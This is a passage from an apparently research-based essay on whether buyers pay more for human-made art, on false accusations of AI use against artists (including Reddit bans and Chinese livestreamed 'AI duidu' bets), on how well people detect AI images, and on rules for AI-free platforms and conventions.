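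This is weak evidence about art buyers, since the pollsters did not check whether respondents had ever bought a picture. They also didn't ask how much less people would pay, so the 79 percent could include both people who wanted a 10 percent discount and people who wouldn't accept a generated picture for free. In the same poll, 59 percent thought AI-generated art could gain value over time.

*Struggle Premium* (2026) similarly reports that 72.9 percent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. They didn't have to spend any money to give that answer, though, and it sounds kinder to artists than saying no.

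### What people do with real money

People's stated opinions of AI work often differ from how they behave when they have to pay. In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or AI. Those who saw the AI label rated the story lower, but they spent just as long reading it and were willing to give up as much money and do as much work to finish it. Afterwards, almost 40 percent of participants said they would have paid less for a story written by AI, according to Stuff (2025). Readers may pay to learn how a story ends regardless of who wrote it, so the result may not apply to a print bought to hang on a wall.

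Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *Creative destruction*, set up a small market for computer games. Participants designed simple games by sending instructions to an AI coding agent, and another AI designed games by writing a single message to the same agent. Consumers said how much they would pay to play each game for at least a minute instead of a plain version, under a payment rule that rewarded honest answers.

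In the first study, consumers offered an average of 47 cents for the AI's games and 37 cents for those designed by people. In a later study, games by professionals, including 70 graphic designers, also did worse than the AI's. Across the studies, the AI's games earned 6.8 cents more than people's among consumers who weren't told who had designed each game and 6.0 cents more among those who were. The gap between those two figures could easily be chance. Consumers who were told had noticed the information, since they later remembered the designer correctly for 93 percent of games.

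This is good evidence that people will not automatically pay extra for a human designer. It is weaker evidence about work made without AI, because an AI wrote the code for every game, so buyers who objected to AI had no alternative. The amounts were also tiny, and nobody was buying a gift or a portrait of a character they had invented.

There is less evidence on pictures. Prisse (2026), in *The Creativity of AI*, commissioned drawings, logos and watercolours from artists and used Stable Diffusion to make new versions of them. Participants rated the AI versions as more creative and bid more for the AI landscapes. The human and AI versions were different pictures, so the bids don't show how much extra people would pay for a picture because they knew a person had made it.

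An auction with labels can directly measure whether buyers value human-made work more. Lane, Pickard and Walker reported in 2025 that consumers in their laboratory auction were indifferent between human and AI production. *Valuing AI Art* (2026) describes a larger test by the same project, using A5 prints and mugs with haikus on them. Each participant gets £12 and bids on ten items, knowing either that people made all of them or that AI did. The highest bidder in a group of four wins but pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than an item is worth to them. The researchers first select human and AI images of similar appeal whose origin people can't guess. With about 250 participants for each label, they could expect to detect a difference of roughly 58p in the average bid. They predicted that the AI label would lower bids. Hamburg University of Technology's *A Silver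 Lining?* (2026) announced the project's new working paper in July.

Evidence from sales outside the laboratory is mixed. Buyers on the stock-image site that Goldberg and Lam studied bought many images labelled as AI-made. A portrait of Alan Turing by the robot Ai-Da sold for $1.08 million in November 2024, according to Columbia Business School, but collectors at that price may be paying for a historical curiosity. The buyers in the Chinese community knew about image generators and still commissioned human artists. They told Shen and colleagues that they valued the labour and care, and saw talking to the artist as part of what they were paying for.

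### How large a premium, and for how long?

Włodarczyk predicts that human-made work will cost 300 to 500 percent more than similar work by AI. He bases this on the prices of handmade goods, such as tables that cost 250 to 300 percent more than factory ones. The comparison isn't very convincing, because a handmade table may use better wood and last longer, whereas a digital painting may be no better as a file than a generated picture. None of the experiments with real money found a premium close to that size.

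Even if buyers pay a substantial premium for human-made work, artists might not be able to live on it. Suppose a client would pay £40 for a generated portrait of her role-playing character and £60, a 50% premium, for an equally good one by a person. An illustrator who needs two days to paint it and charges £400 still couldn't sell it to her, because she would have to value the human-made portrait at ten times the price of the generated one.

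Some clients prefer human-made work, and an illustrator who paints 50 commissions a year needs at most 50 of them. The experiments mostly report averages, which could hide a small group of people willing to pay far more for human work. These people seem most likely to be private clients, who deal with the artist directly and often want something personal. A company that needs a picture for a web page has less reason to care who or what made it, unless its own customers would complain.

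De Rooij suspects that the bias against AI art will fade, as resistance to photography did. In the experiments he reviewed, younger people showed much less of it, and it was weaker in laboratories and galleries than online. But younger people may become more attached to human-made work as they get older, or as they see more generated pictures. The experiments were published before October 2024, and generated pictures have improved since then, which could make people more relaxed about AI or make human skill seem rarer.

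Chen and colleagues' results suggest that buyers tend to believe a person made whatever they like best, so a seller can collect the premium on an attractive generated picture simply by not disclosing that it was generated. If buyers come to expect this, they may stop paying extra to honest artists too, unless those artists can show how they made their work.

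## Harassment, accusations and the proof of human authorship

Artists who charge more for human-made work need buyers to believe that they made it themselves. A public accusation of AI use can destroy that trust even if it is false. People who openly use generators don't have to prove how they made their pictures, but some people abuse them for using AI. Members of both groups complain of harassment, which can mean anything from a rude comment to a death threat.

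### Criticism, exclusion and harassment

Criticism is about a picture or a decision. Taylor and colleagues describe people calling the AI-completed version of Keith Haring's *Unfinished Painting* disrespectful, which was criticism, however angry they were. Exclusion denies somebody a place or a job, as when a forum removes a generated picture or an art director stops hiring an illustrator who used AI. It can be unfair, particularly if the art director has the facts wrong, but clients who want human-made work must be free to turn down work made with AI. Harassment targets the person, through threats, repeated insults or attempts to get other people to join in.

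Criticism is harder to distinguish from harassment when many people complain at once. In *Not Everything is AI Art*, the YouTuber Benn Jordan writes that every video he has released in the last couple of years has drawn comments shaming him for using AI artwork, some disappointed and others angry. Each commenter may have written only one sentence and would probably call it criticism, but Jordan receives all of the comments.

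Some people who openly used AI have reported death threats. In October 2022, days after the Korean illustrator Kim Jung Gi died, a French former game developer known as 5you released a model trained on Kim's drawings and called it a homage. He told the news site Rest of World that he had received death threats, and asked it to use only his online name. That December, Ammaar Reshi, a designer in California, made a children's book in a weekend with ChatGPT and Midjourney and sold it on Amazon. Time magazine reported that he had received death threats and messages encouraging self-harm. Artists had serious objections to both projects, which they could raise without threatening anyone. Kim could not consent to the use of his drawings, and Reshi's book depended on a generator trained on illustrators' work.

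People who use AI for only part of their work also worry about their reputations. Winters, in *All Art Is Human Art, Part 3*, argues that compulsory AI labels encourage "witch hunts" and ruin careers over a "purity test". Buyers may have good reasons to want labels, but hostile people can use them to find targets, so a site that requires labels also needs moderators who will deal with abuse.

### Hostility on Reddit

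Nobody seems to have measured what share of people who use image generators have been harassed. The closest evidence is in *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). The researchers collected posts made between November 2022 and June 2026 in 21 Reddit forums devoted to opposing, supporting or debating AI, and in four forums about AI in general. Removing deleted and very short posts left about 65,000 from the first group and about 271,000 from the second.

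A language model then labelled a post as toxic if it was rude or unreasonable enough that somebody might leave the discussion, and chose the post's main target. The researchers checked the model against 766 posts they had labelled by hand. It found 79 percent of the toxic posts in that sample, and 73 percent of the posts it flagged were toxic.

In the forums devoted to the dispute, 30 percent of posts were toxic, compared with 4.4 percent in the general ones. Many of the toxic posts attacked people on the other side:

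| | Toxic posts | Share of toxic posts attacking the other side | Attacks on the other side as a share of all posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro-AI forums | 35.6% | 67.2% | 24% |
| Anti-AI forums | 29.1% | 46.5% | 14% |

(The last column multiplies the other two.)

The difference in toxicity between the two camps could easily be due to chance, because there were only four pro-AI forums and rates varied widely between forums. The anti-AI forums were also much busier. They had about 5,600 posts attacking people who use or support AI, while the pro-AI forums had about 3,500 attacking AI's opponents.

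These figures count rude posts rather than the people hurt by them. An insult aimed at "AI bros" in a forum that AI users avoid may not upset anyone in particular. The category also includes people who promote chatbots and have never made a picture. But the study left out comments, private messages and posts that moderators had removed, which probably contain much of the worst abuse. In ordinary art forums, Matatov and colleagues found that comments accusing pictures of being AI-made grew more hostile during 2023.

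Zhang and colleagues also found a few posts about acting directly against opponents. In pro-AI forums, some people proposed reporting AI's critics to Reddit's administrators or organising votes against them, and seven posts documented harassment that AI supporters said they had received. In anti-AI forums, people suggested reporting AI-made images as spam, or re-uploading AI-made videos so that copyright software would catch them. The moderators of one anti-AI forum announced in 2023 that they were banning AI supporters by hand because the bots that usually did it were down. The researchers found only 25 posts about harassment or pressure in the two camps' forums, but they searched mainly for the names of anti-AI tools and would have missed most posts that didn't mention one.

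### The r/Art ban

The best-known false accusation against a human artist dates from 27 December 2022. Ben Moran, an illustrator in Vietnam, had posted a picture called *A Muse in Warzone* to r/Art, a Reddit forum with 22 million members. Moderators removed it and banned Moran, saying the picture broke the forum's rule against AI art. Artnet News and VICE reported the case and quoted the moderator's replies from a screenshot Moran published.

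Moran was lead artist at a studio commissioned to make a book cover. The picture, a fantasy scene in a style that generators often imitate, took about a month. Moran made it in Photoshop by reworking a colleague's draft, and offered to send the moderators the layered file. One of them answered "I don't believe you", adding that the design looked so much like AI that it didn't matter whether Moran had painted it. The moderator advised Moran to find a different style, saying nobody would believe a denial, and then blocked further messages for 30 days.

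The moderators gave no evidence beyond the picture's appearance, and they turned down the best evidence available. Moran posted proof and reference pictures on Twitter, and Artnet News reported as fact that the illustration was not AI-generated. But the publicity may have made the moderators less willing to correct their mistake. One moderator told VICE that trolls had flooded the forum after Moran's tweets, and that reversing the ban would let the trolls "dictate the state of the community".

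Moran didn't object to keeping AI-made work out. The artist had written on Instagram nine days earlier that people should create visual art with a pen, not with typed commands.

### Later accusations

Accusers could often have avoided a mistake with a few minutes' research. In June 2024 the artist Johanna Tarkela asked people to compare a suspicious picture with the artist's portfolio before saying anything. In a post quoted by Willison (2024), she described how upsetting it was, after decades of practice, to have "some 'detection site'" label her work as AI-made and to see people repeat this as fact. Later that year, an art school's online quiz presented Gwenn Seemel's painting of an Oregon waterfall as AI-made. Seemel (2024), in *Milan Art Institute’s Epic AI Error*, points out that a reverse image search leads straight to her website. At first, viewers who had correctly guessed that a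 person made the painting believed the school and thought they were wrong.

An accusation can also threaten an artist's work directly. Ori Peer, a filmmaker and 3D animator in Montreal, had a film in a Vancouver festival when somebody accused him of generating it with AI and tried to get the screening cancelled. "Fortunately, I recorded my 3D process," he said in It's Nice That's *Humans only! This website invites artists to animate anti-AI disclaimers* (2026). The experience led him to start a collection of no-AI badges by other artists. Alexandr SubSensus, who posted a short animation on Reddit, also had to show he had made it himself in the 3D program Blender, according to Creative Bloq's *Blender artist has to prove their work isn't AI*.

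Famous artists are also accused, but they have more people to vouch for them. In early December 2026 the Chinese painter Li Chen posted a picture with a caption saying that everyone now suspected him of using AI too and asking what he should do. Li is a professor at the Lu Xun Academy of Fine Arts and drew 128 illustrations for a widely used school textbook series. The post received 23,000 likes and nearly 4,000 comments, according to *知名画家被质疑用AI创作后发帖求助* (2026), a report by 百姓关注, a Chinese broadcaster's news account. Many people defended him, and some recognised his style from their schoolbooks.

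Luccioni and LaCroix write that new artists and authors are more likely to be accused of using AI because they haven't yet developed a signature style. Most of their evidence is about writers, some of whom have lost book deals or places on prize lists over suspected AI use, and they report that Black and other nonwhite authors have suffered disproportionately. Nobody seems to have checked whether the same is true of illustrators.

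Nobody has counted how many accusations against artists are false. The press mostly reports cases in which the artist had good proof or a long public record. Some accused artists who have neither are probably innocent, though some accusations are correct.

### How well people recognise AI-made images

Accusers often have only the finished picture to go on. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?*, Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues (2025) used an online game built at Microsoft to test how well people can identify AI-made images by looking at them. During one week in August 2024, about 12,500 players made 287,000 judgements about whether images were real or AI-made. They were right 62 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for guessing.

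The game showed players real photographs mixed with photorealistic images from DALL-E 3, Midjourney, Stable Diffusion and other generators, but no drawings or paintings. Some of the images were real photographs in which AI had replaced a single object, and players got these wrong more often than right. They did best with pictures of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes.

Only three of the thousand or so images fooled more than 80 percent of players, and all three were real. The one that fooled the most, which about 87 percent of players called AI-made, showed American soldiers in Afghanistan in unusual light, with a helicopter whose blades looked frozen because of the fast shutter. People who associate AI with a certain polished look can make the same mistake about the work of a photographer or painter who likes that look.

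People did better in a Northwestern University test, in which more than 50,000 participants recognised 76 percent of the AI-made images and 74 percent of the real photographs, Kellogg Insight reports. Matthew Groh, one of the researchers, thinks people do much better when they study an image than when they scroll past it. *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), from the same group, reports that participants called 63 percent of images fake at first, but became less suspicious after seeing a few. People who have just started looking for AI-made pictures may therefore mistake too many real ones for fakes.

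Accusers may also be more confident than they should be. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (2025) suggests that people remember the fakes they caught and don't notice the ones that fooled them. Accusers may also not notice when they have wrongly accused someone, since an artist who can't prove they made the work may stop replying.

The best evidence about art comes from the University of Chicago team that also tested detection software. Ha, Passananti and colleagues (2024), in *Organic or Diffused*, used 280 works by human artists and 350 AI-made images in seven styles, including anime, fantasy, watercolour and photography. Members of the public wrongly called 41 percent of the human works AI-made. For 3,803 professional artists who volunteered through social media, the figure was 24 percent. For 13 artists with experience of spotting AI, it was 21 percent. (These figures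 leave out answers of "not sure".)

The experts recognised 85 percent of the AI-made images, and their experience helped them more with these than with human-made ones. They often treated an artist's mistake as a sign of AI. In a painting of a moonlit bedroom, for example, the shadow of the window latch was slightly out of line with the latch itself. Several experts were frustrated to learn that a person had painted pictures they had judged to be AI-made because of errors like this. Less skilled artists make more such errors, so experts may be more likely to accuse them falsely.

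### What happens in a gallery of 1,000 pictures

Even fairly good judges will make many false accusations if most of the pictures they look at are human-made. Suppose a gallery has 1,000 pictures, 100 of them AI-made, and its visitors are right 62 percent of the time about both kinds. If they make an accusation about every picture they think is AI-made, they will be right about 62 pictures and wrong about 342, which is 38 percent of the 900 human-made ones. The table compares these results with those for visitors as accurate as the artists in the Chicago test.

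| Who judges the 1,000 pictures | Correct accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who are right 62% of the time | 62 | 342 | 85% |
| Professional artists | 75 | 212 | 74% |
| Artists with experience of spotting AI | 85 | 187 | 69% |

The share of accusations that are false depends heavily on how common AI-made pictures are. If 500 of the 1,000 pictures were AI-made, people who are right 62 percent of the time would make 310 correct accusations and 190 false ones, so only 38 percent would be false.

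Accusers in real communities probably do better than this, because most people speak up only when they feel fairly sure, and some look through the artist's earlier work first. But the generators in these tests are more than two years old, and their images had more visible faults than today's. Asking more people doesn't necessarily help, because they may all make the same mistake. For example, a group of the game's players voting on the soldiers' photograph would almost certainly have wrongly called it AI-generated.

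### Keeping proof

Artists can reduce their risk by keeping evidence of how they made a picture. Hackaday's *How Do You Prove An AI Didn't Make Your Art?* (2023) explains that somebody who paints on a tablet makes thousands of strokes and adds layers and effects along the way. A recording or series of snapshots can show this process, whereas a generator usually produces a finished image at once. The article also warns that people might eventually use AI to fake progress pictures or even a screen recording, and that artists might then have to film themselves at work.

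Proving human authorship has become a routine burden for some artists. In the Chinese commission community that Shen and colleagues studied, people described keeping sketches, project files and recordings in case somebody challenged them. Some accusers treat a sudden change of style as a sign of AI, so artists may also avoid experimenting. The r/Art moderator's advice to Moran therefore looks particularly unhelpful, because an artist who switches styles to avoid one accusation may invite another.

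McLennan writes in *It's Getting Expensive to Prove You're a Human Artist* that contests now demand a documented history of an artist's inspiration, and that insurers want evidence of human authorship before they will cover a production. An artist who works from memory or threw away her thumbnail sketches could have trouble meeting such a demand even if she has never used generative AI.

Accusing an artist of using AI takes much less effort than disproving the accusation. Liu, writing in the London School of Economics' student newspaper, observes that one comment saying a picture looks like AI can leave the artist trying to prove her innocence. The artist may then spend an evening finding old files and explaining them to strangers.

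Evidence of process may also make things worse for an accused artist. Shen and colleagues heard about an artist who posted a video of his process, and viewers complained that it began with clean line work instead of a rough draft. One accuser was suspicious of a layered file because a highly finished detail had no underpainting. These can be real signs of AI use, but some artists draw straight in ink, and others merge their layers to keep the file small. Process evidence is most useful when the person judging it knows how the artist normally works.

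### The AI duidu

The same Chinese community, which trades in anime-style character pictures, has developed a public test called an AI duidu (对赌, a bet between two sides). An artist suspected of secretly using AI draws a new picture on a livestream, and other members vote on whether she used AI for the old one. Shen and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had taken part. Eleven had been accusers, five intermediaries and three accused artists; two had filled more than one role. All 17 were women aged 18 to 32, and the researchers had contacted them through the social media site Xiaohongshu.

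A duidu starts with a challenge to a picture's human authorship. Someone notices, for example, a braided necklace that breaks off where it should meet the beads, or a picture that doesn't match the artist's other samples. Most people keep such doubts to themselves or share them only with friends, partly because they fear the artist's fans. If the argument becomes public and heated, either side can propose a bet, and accused artists do so surprisingly often.

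The two sides then agree on terms. Each usually stakes two or three times the price of one of the artist's commissions, although some bet only a public apology. They choose an intermediary to hold the money, run the vote and announce the result. The earliest duidus had no stakes. People added them because artists could otherwise walk away, and because innocent artists deserved some compensation.

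On the livestream, the artist draws something similar to the disputed picture. The accuser often chooses the subject and reveals it only after the stream has begun, so the artist cannot generate an image in advance. Viewers always see the canvas, and under stricter rules a second camera films the artist's hands and desk. Streams normally last two hours, though some have lasted overnight. Audiences range from three or four people to several thousand.

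Finally, eligible members vote. They may have to show receipts for past commissions, or a certificate from Mihuashi, a large commission platform. They compare how the artist builds up a draft, chooses colours and handles difficult details, and check whether odd mistakes in the disputed picture appear again. In one case, 157 of 202 voters (78 percent) decided the artist had used AI. In another, in which each side had staked 800 yuan, 252 of 287 (88 percent) reached the same verdict.

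Artists hardly ever win a duidu. Interviewees reported 20 cases, some of which may be the same duidu. Accusers had won ten, eight had been cancelled and two were still in progress. One interviewee guessed that "maybe ten or twenty" artists had ever cleared themselves this way. Another thought this was because people rarely challenge an artist unless the signs are strong. That may be true, but most interviewees were accusers or intermediaries, and the study included no artists who had won.

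### How a drawing bet can go wrong

A livestream can show whether an artist is able to draw something like the disputed picture, but not how she made the picture itself. A few minutes of sketching may expose someone who can barely draw, but a skilled artist who used AI to save time can draw by hand on a livestream and pass. One interviewee remembered a well-known artist who could clearly have drawn the disputed picture, but whom many people still suspected of using AI to retouch it.

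Artists who made their work themselves can still fail when they try to prove it by drawing on a livestream. One drew for four hours after a full day at work while viewers mocked her, and was not very happy with the result. Another stream limited bathroom breaks to five minutes. Some artists stopped correcting their lines because they thought a correction would look suspicious. An illustrator who normally takes a week over a picture, with long breaks and many false starts, may produce something much worse in two hours while viewers comment on every stroke.

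The person drawing on camera may be a stand-in. In one case, the person negotiating through an account turned out to be speaking for another artist who lived near an art academy. A stand-in is hard to detect if the camera shows only a screen or a pair of hands. An artist could also copy from a reference picture just off camera.

The intermediaries have no formal qualifications, and one disappeared with the money. Interviewees also described intermediaries who took bribes, received a share of the stakes or gathered evidence for the accuser. Rules could change the day before a stream or during it. One accused artist believed that finishing the drawing by hand would be enough to win, and learned only after losing that it wasn't.

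Artists can't easily avoid these risks by refusing, because many members treat a refusal as an admission of guilt. One interviewee pointed out, though, that plenty of artists are socially anxious. Accusers feel some pressure too, since people may dismiss a claim that the accuser won't bet on.

The disputes can turn into harassment, with insults and personal attacks in comments and private messages. One 18-year-old artist, whose duidu ended in cancellation, reported online bullying to the police, who opened a case for insult. Another interviewee warned that many community members are minors and that a public fight could push someone into a crisis.

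The votes are also less conclusive than they look, because the voters have all watched the same stream and may have read the same comments. A majority of 88 percent therefore doesn't mean there is an 88 percent chance that the artist used AI. In at least one case, the organisers muted viewers who disagreed. Duidu voters, many of whom are artists, have much more evidence than the players who misjudged the soldiers' photograph, but nobody has tested how often the voters are right. To test this, researchers would need to run duidus about pictures whose origin they already knew.

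### Deterrence and the cleared artist

Most of the interviewees knew that a duidu couldn't prove how someone had made a picture, but defended it as a deterrent. One called it "a filter". Another argued that the practice does more good than harm because public scrutiny makes it riskier to use AI in secret. The deterrence argument is plausible for artists who sell pictures far beyond their ability, since they have good reason to fear a livestream, but less convincing for skilled artists, who could use AI and still pass.

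No one has measured whether undisclosed AI use has fallen since duidus became common. An artist who loses one may be blacklisted and lose her platform certificate, but she can open a new account, and clients outside the community may never hear about the loss. False accusations also weaken the deterrent, because an illustrator who thinks she could lose a duidu whether or not she uses AI has less reason to avoid using it.

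An artist who wins can collect the stake if the other side deposited it and the intermediary is honest, but she has hardly any way to repair her reputation. People who read the accusation may never see the result, and some who do may remain suspicious. The interviewees suggested improvements such as letting an online marketplace hold the money, watching the artist in person, replacing intermediaries with software, or building a platform with certified voters. These would make cheating harder, but they wouldn't help an innocent artist recover the clients she lost during the dispute.

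A private check would avoid much of this harm. A commission platform could ask the artist for her working files, then have an experienced illustrator watch her sketch for ten minutes if the files left serious doubt. That should catch the clearest frauds, which a duidu is also best at catching. If a public accusation turned out to be wrong, the platform could require a correction in the same place, where the same people would be likely to see it.

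## Spaces that admit only human-made work

A human-made-only space is a platform, market, forum, event or award whose rules exclude AI-made work. Written rules let artists know what they may bring before anyone accuses them. But the wording varies widely, so the same picture can satisfy one rule and break another.

### What the rules protect

Art forums ban AI-made images mainly to protect learning and attention. On portfolio sites, a ban also helps art directors trust that an artist can do the work she shows. In asset shops, a ban protects sellers' income from large numbers of cheap AI-made assets and saves buyers from sorting through them.

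Conventions have a limited number of tables. Steph Windross, a game designer who campaigned for a ban at UK Games Expo, complained that an AI user takes "valuable space away from a real creator", according to Wargamer's *Tabletop creators push back against AI at UK Games Expo 2026* (2026). Awards are even scarcer, and a generated picture that wins one takes the money and publicity from another entrant.

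A space's purpose should affect its rule on AI-made work. An art show concerned only with protecting artists' income could let people display AI-made pictures but not sell them, as San Diego Comic-Con's did until January 2026. A beginners' forum has good reason to exclude them even though nobody sells anything there.

### Rules on Reddit

Each Reddit forum sets its own rules. *AI Rules?* (Lloyd, Gosciak et al., 2025) compared the rules of English-language forums in July 2023 and November 2024. Among the 227,737 forums that appeared both times, the number with a rule about AI rose from 1,348 to 2,808. That is only 1.2 percent of the forums, but the share was 17 percent among the largest 1 percent. Art forums were especially likely to have such a rule.

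The team then used a language model to sort 4,458 individual AI rules, after checking its labels against their own on a sample. The rules cover text and video as well as images, though 57 percent mention images or art. A rule could fall into more than one row of this table.

| What the rule does | Share of AI rules |
|---|---|
| Bans AI-made content without exceptions | 55% |
| Bans it with exceptions or conditions | 24% |
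| Expressly allows some use | 19% |
| Requires disclosure | 18% |
| Requires AI-made content | 1% |

Moderators most often justified their rules by saying that AI-made content was low-quality (13 percent), inauthentic (12 percent) or low-effort (11 percent). Only 3 percent mentioned ethics. At least 43 percent gave none of the 11 reasons on the team's list, which means that many just wrote something like "No AI".

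Consent and payment, which matter so much to professional artists, are almost absent from the stated reasons for AI rules. This is partly because the data cover all of Reddit. In forums about celebrities, for example, "inauthentic" usually refers to doctored photographs. In art forums, a quarter of the AI rules also dealt with copyright, mostly by asking for attribution or original work. Lloyd and colleagues point out that moderators tend to write a rule after an incident, so a forum without a rule may never have had an argument about AI.

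About 49 of the rules instead required AI-made content. One read "Only post images generated by Ai, that's it". Another Reddit forum, r/DefendingAIArt, removes arguments against AI art and sends people who want a debate to a separate forum. These rules protect some of the same things as the bans, such as members' ability to learn from each other's work. In *Tracing Everyday AI Literacy Discussions at Scale*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) studied AI-related posts from 80 creative forums, including some devoted to AI art. They found people sharing prompts and asking for help to improve them, an exchange in which a pencil drawing would be of little use.

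### Cara

Cara is a portfolio site and social network for artists that bans AI-made images. It also puts a NoAI tag on everything its members upload, as Shibu reported in Entrepreneur. It launched in January 2023 and stayed small until about the start of June 2024, when artists were angry about Meta's plans to train AI on Instagram posts. Cara grew from 40,000 to 650,000 users in about a week, according to My Modern Met's *Cara, the Anti-AI Social Media Platform for Artists*. Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara* later put the figure at one million. Cara doesn't seem to have published a newer total, and a count of accounts wouldn't show how many people still visit.

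Cara advertises in its App Store description job listings from large game studios, a link to the anti-imitation tool Glaze, and a detector that "automatically filters out AI images" from portfolios. Automatic filtering saves moderators a lot of work, but a false positive could hide a human artist's picture.

Cara's narrow membership helps artists get feedback but may limit their income. Android Authority's *What is Cara?* doubts that a network made by artists for artists can last without casual viewers, who are also the people likely to commission portraits of their role-playing characters. Jingna Zhang, the photographer who founded Cara, told Creative Bloq that staying small had helped it avoid many of the problems of larger sites. At that time it had no algorithm to recommend pictures. Revoy, in *A critique of Cara.app*, praised Cara's stand against generative AI but predicted that the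 site would get worse anyway, because one company controls it and its software is closed. Artists who move there for its AI policy are relying on the owner not to change it. Artfol, a smaller app, now also calls itself an "AI-Free Art Community" and has a market for commissions.

### Cubebrush

Cubebrush, Fab's rival, says it doesn't accept AI content on its marketplace, but it enforces this by hiding products. According to 80 Level's *Cubebrush Marketplace Prohibits AI-Generated Content*, staff used to find and hide AI-made products by hand. Sellers now have to tag these products themselves. The tag hides a product throughout the shop, including in the seller's own catalogue, so people can reach it only through a direct link. Staff delete any untagged AI-made products they notice and ban sellers who repeatedly leave off the tag.

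Cubebrush keeps AI-made work away from ordinary shoppers, but sellers can still send a link to somebody who wants it. A seller who tags a product honestly loses nearly all casual sales, a bigger loss than on Fab, so Cubebrush depends more on its staff to find untagged products.

### UK Games Expo's rule

In November 2025 the organisers of UK Games Expo, the country's largest tabletop games convention, angered many designers by running a paid promotion for *Gates of Krystalia*, a role-playing game with AI-generated images. One of the game's founders told Wargamer that a single artist on the team used AI, and only "during early exploration stages".

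The organisers still had no AI policy when the June 2026 show opened. With help from the publisher Rowan, Rook & Decard, Windross had printed bright red "Human Made" signs for other stallholders to display. She didn't think a boycott would work, because the organisers could give her table to someone else, possibly an AI user. The signs let exhibitors make their point in front of customers. Many customers told Windross that the signs helped, but that they wished they didn't have to think about AI while shopping.

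At a panel during the show, the designer Evie Moriarty asked who would buy from a company that openly used generative AI in its creative work, and few people raised their hands. Almost everyone did when she asked about a company that used it for logistics. A show of hands among people who came to hear about AI is weak evidence about customers in general, but the rule that followed draws a similar distinction.

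UK Games Expo's *AI Policy*, published in late September, bars exhibitors from displaying or selling anything that AI tools created "completely or in significant part". This applies to art and text in games, and to books, clothing and craft items. Exhibitors may still use software for spell-checking, minor editing, production and accessibility, as long as humans carry out "the central creative process". The organisers have "absolute discretion" to make an exhibitor remove stock. If the exhibitor refuses, the organisers may close the stand and ban the exhibitor from future shows.

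The UK Games Expo policy doesn't define "significant" or include a procedure for appeals. Girdwood (2026), in *UK Games Expo bans generative AI art and text*, lists AI-generated concept art and text written even "in part" by a language model as prohibited, but the policy itself is less strict about text and doesn't mention concept art. A publisher who relied on Girdwood's list might pulp a book that the organisers would have accepted. In *UK Games Expo bans AI-generated work via a new policy*, the journalist Khee Hoon Chan (2026) reports asking the organisers how they would identify AI-made products and getting no immediate reply.

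Small publishers had already complained about how much work it takes to prove authorship. Geek Native's *The Tabletop AI Tax* (2026) reports from the June panel that an accusation can stop all other work at a small company while staff look for layered files, check contracts and write a public statement. The publisher often doesn't have the best evidence, because freelancers drew the art. If five illustrators worked on a rulebook two years ago, the publisher has to find all five and hope they kept their sketches. A large company can give this job to an employee, but at a two-person firm it may delay the next game.

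In October the organisers themselves apologised for a promotional graphic after artists noticed signs of AI in it. According to Girdwood (2026), in *UK Games Expo apologises after social media post*, a member of staff had made the image with ordinary design software and didn't know that one of the filters contained an AI tool. Girdwood asks whether an exhibitor who made the same mistake would be treated as leniently.

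The graphic may not have broken the rule, which covers exhibitors' products and allows minor editing. The organisers apologised without saying how much of the picture the filter had changed. This suggests that many people in the community expect no AI use at all, whatever the policy allows. An exhibitor who stays within the rule's "significant part" limit could still face a public row. The rule's first real test will be the next show, on 4 to 6 June 2027.

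### Other conventions and awards

UK Games Expo adopted its ban later than many other conventions. Chan lists Gen Con, Dragonmeet, MCM Comic Con and Tabletop Scotland among those that already had bans, and Animation Magazine's *San Diego Comic-Con Bans AI from Art Show* (2026) adds GalaxyCon, DragonCon and Emerald City Comic Con. The ban also made the Expo an exception to a pattern that Geek Native's *The Tabletop AI Divide* had described in Britain, where events with strong links to role-playing games and independent artists tended to ban AI, while large board-game and wargaming shows left the choice to customers.

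San Diego Comic-Con's ban is strict but narrow. Artists who apply to the art show agree in writing to follow its rules, and the organisers can remove anyone who breaks them and keep the entry fee. Under the 2026 rules, the show's coordinator alone decides doubtful cases. A separate rule still admits a limited amount of "computer-generated art" if the artist identifies it, so the coordinator may have to decide whether an abstract picture came from an image generator or from an artist's own program.

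The art show is a small part of the convention, with 116 exhibiting artists in 2025. Bleeding Cool noted that Artists' Alley already banned AI art, but Comics Beat cites a 2025 Forbes report that the organisers had no documented policy for the main exhibit floor. A picture that the art show rejected might therefore have been allowed at a company's stand.

Penalties for AI art vary between conventions. Under Los Angeles Comic Con's *Artist Alley AI Policy*, artists may get one written warning and must take the offending work off the table. After a second violation, the organisers may remove them from the event without a refund. At Dragon Con in September 2025, organisers called the police to escort out a vendor selling AI art, 404 Media reported.

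Award jurors can be stricter than conventions. Kleffmann (2026) reports in *Some IGF Jury Members Decline to Vote* that some Independent Games Festival jurors will no longer vote for any game whose developers used generative AI, even to write code. A game with hand-painted art could lose their votes because its programmer used a coding assistant. Florida Poly's *Game Expo Participation Rules* also prohibit AI art, writing, audio and code, but students can read the rules before they start. The festival jurors announced a personal position, so entrants can't know how many other jurors share it.

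### Where the line falls

Suppose an illustrator asks an image generator for a rough sketch of a knight on a bridge. She uses it as a reference and paints the knight and the bridge by hand. Then she uses a generative tool to add a forest behind them, which covers about a quarter of the canvas. The table applies several rules to each use of AI separately. The "finished image only" rule is hypothetical and bans all generated content in the final file but ignores earlier stages.

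| Rule | AI reference sketch | AI background fill |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on "AI-assisted submissions" (a Reddit forum) | Barred | Barred |
| "Partially or wholly" created by AI (Comic-Con's art show) | Unclear | Barred |
| "Completely or in significant part" (UK Games Expo) | Probably allowed, unless the sketch settled the design | Depends on whether a quarter is "significant" |
| "Wholly or substantially generated" (MCM Comic Con) | Allowed | Probably allowed |
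| Finished image only | Allowed | Barred |
| Ban on fully generated, unmodified content (r/NFT) | Allowed | Allowed |

The forest covers more of the canvas, but the sketch may have influenced the picture more. If the illustrator copied the sketch's pose, viewpoint and lighting, many of the decisions that an art director would pay her for came from the generator, even though none of its pixels remain. UK Games Expo's organisers could reasonably say that a human had not carried out the central creative process. They could also decide that she had only used a reference, as she might have used a photograph.

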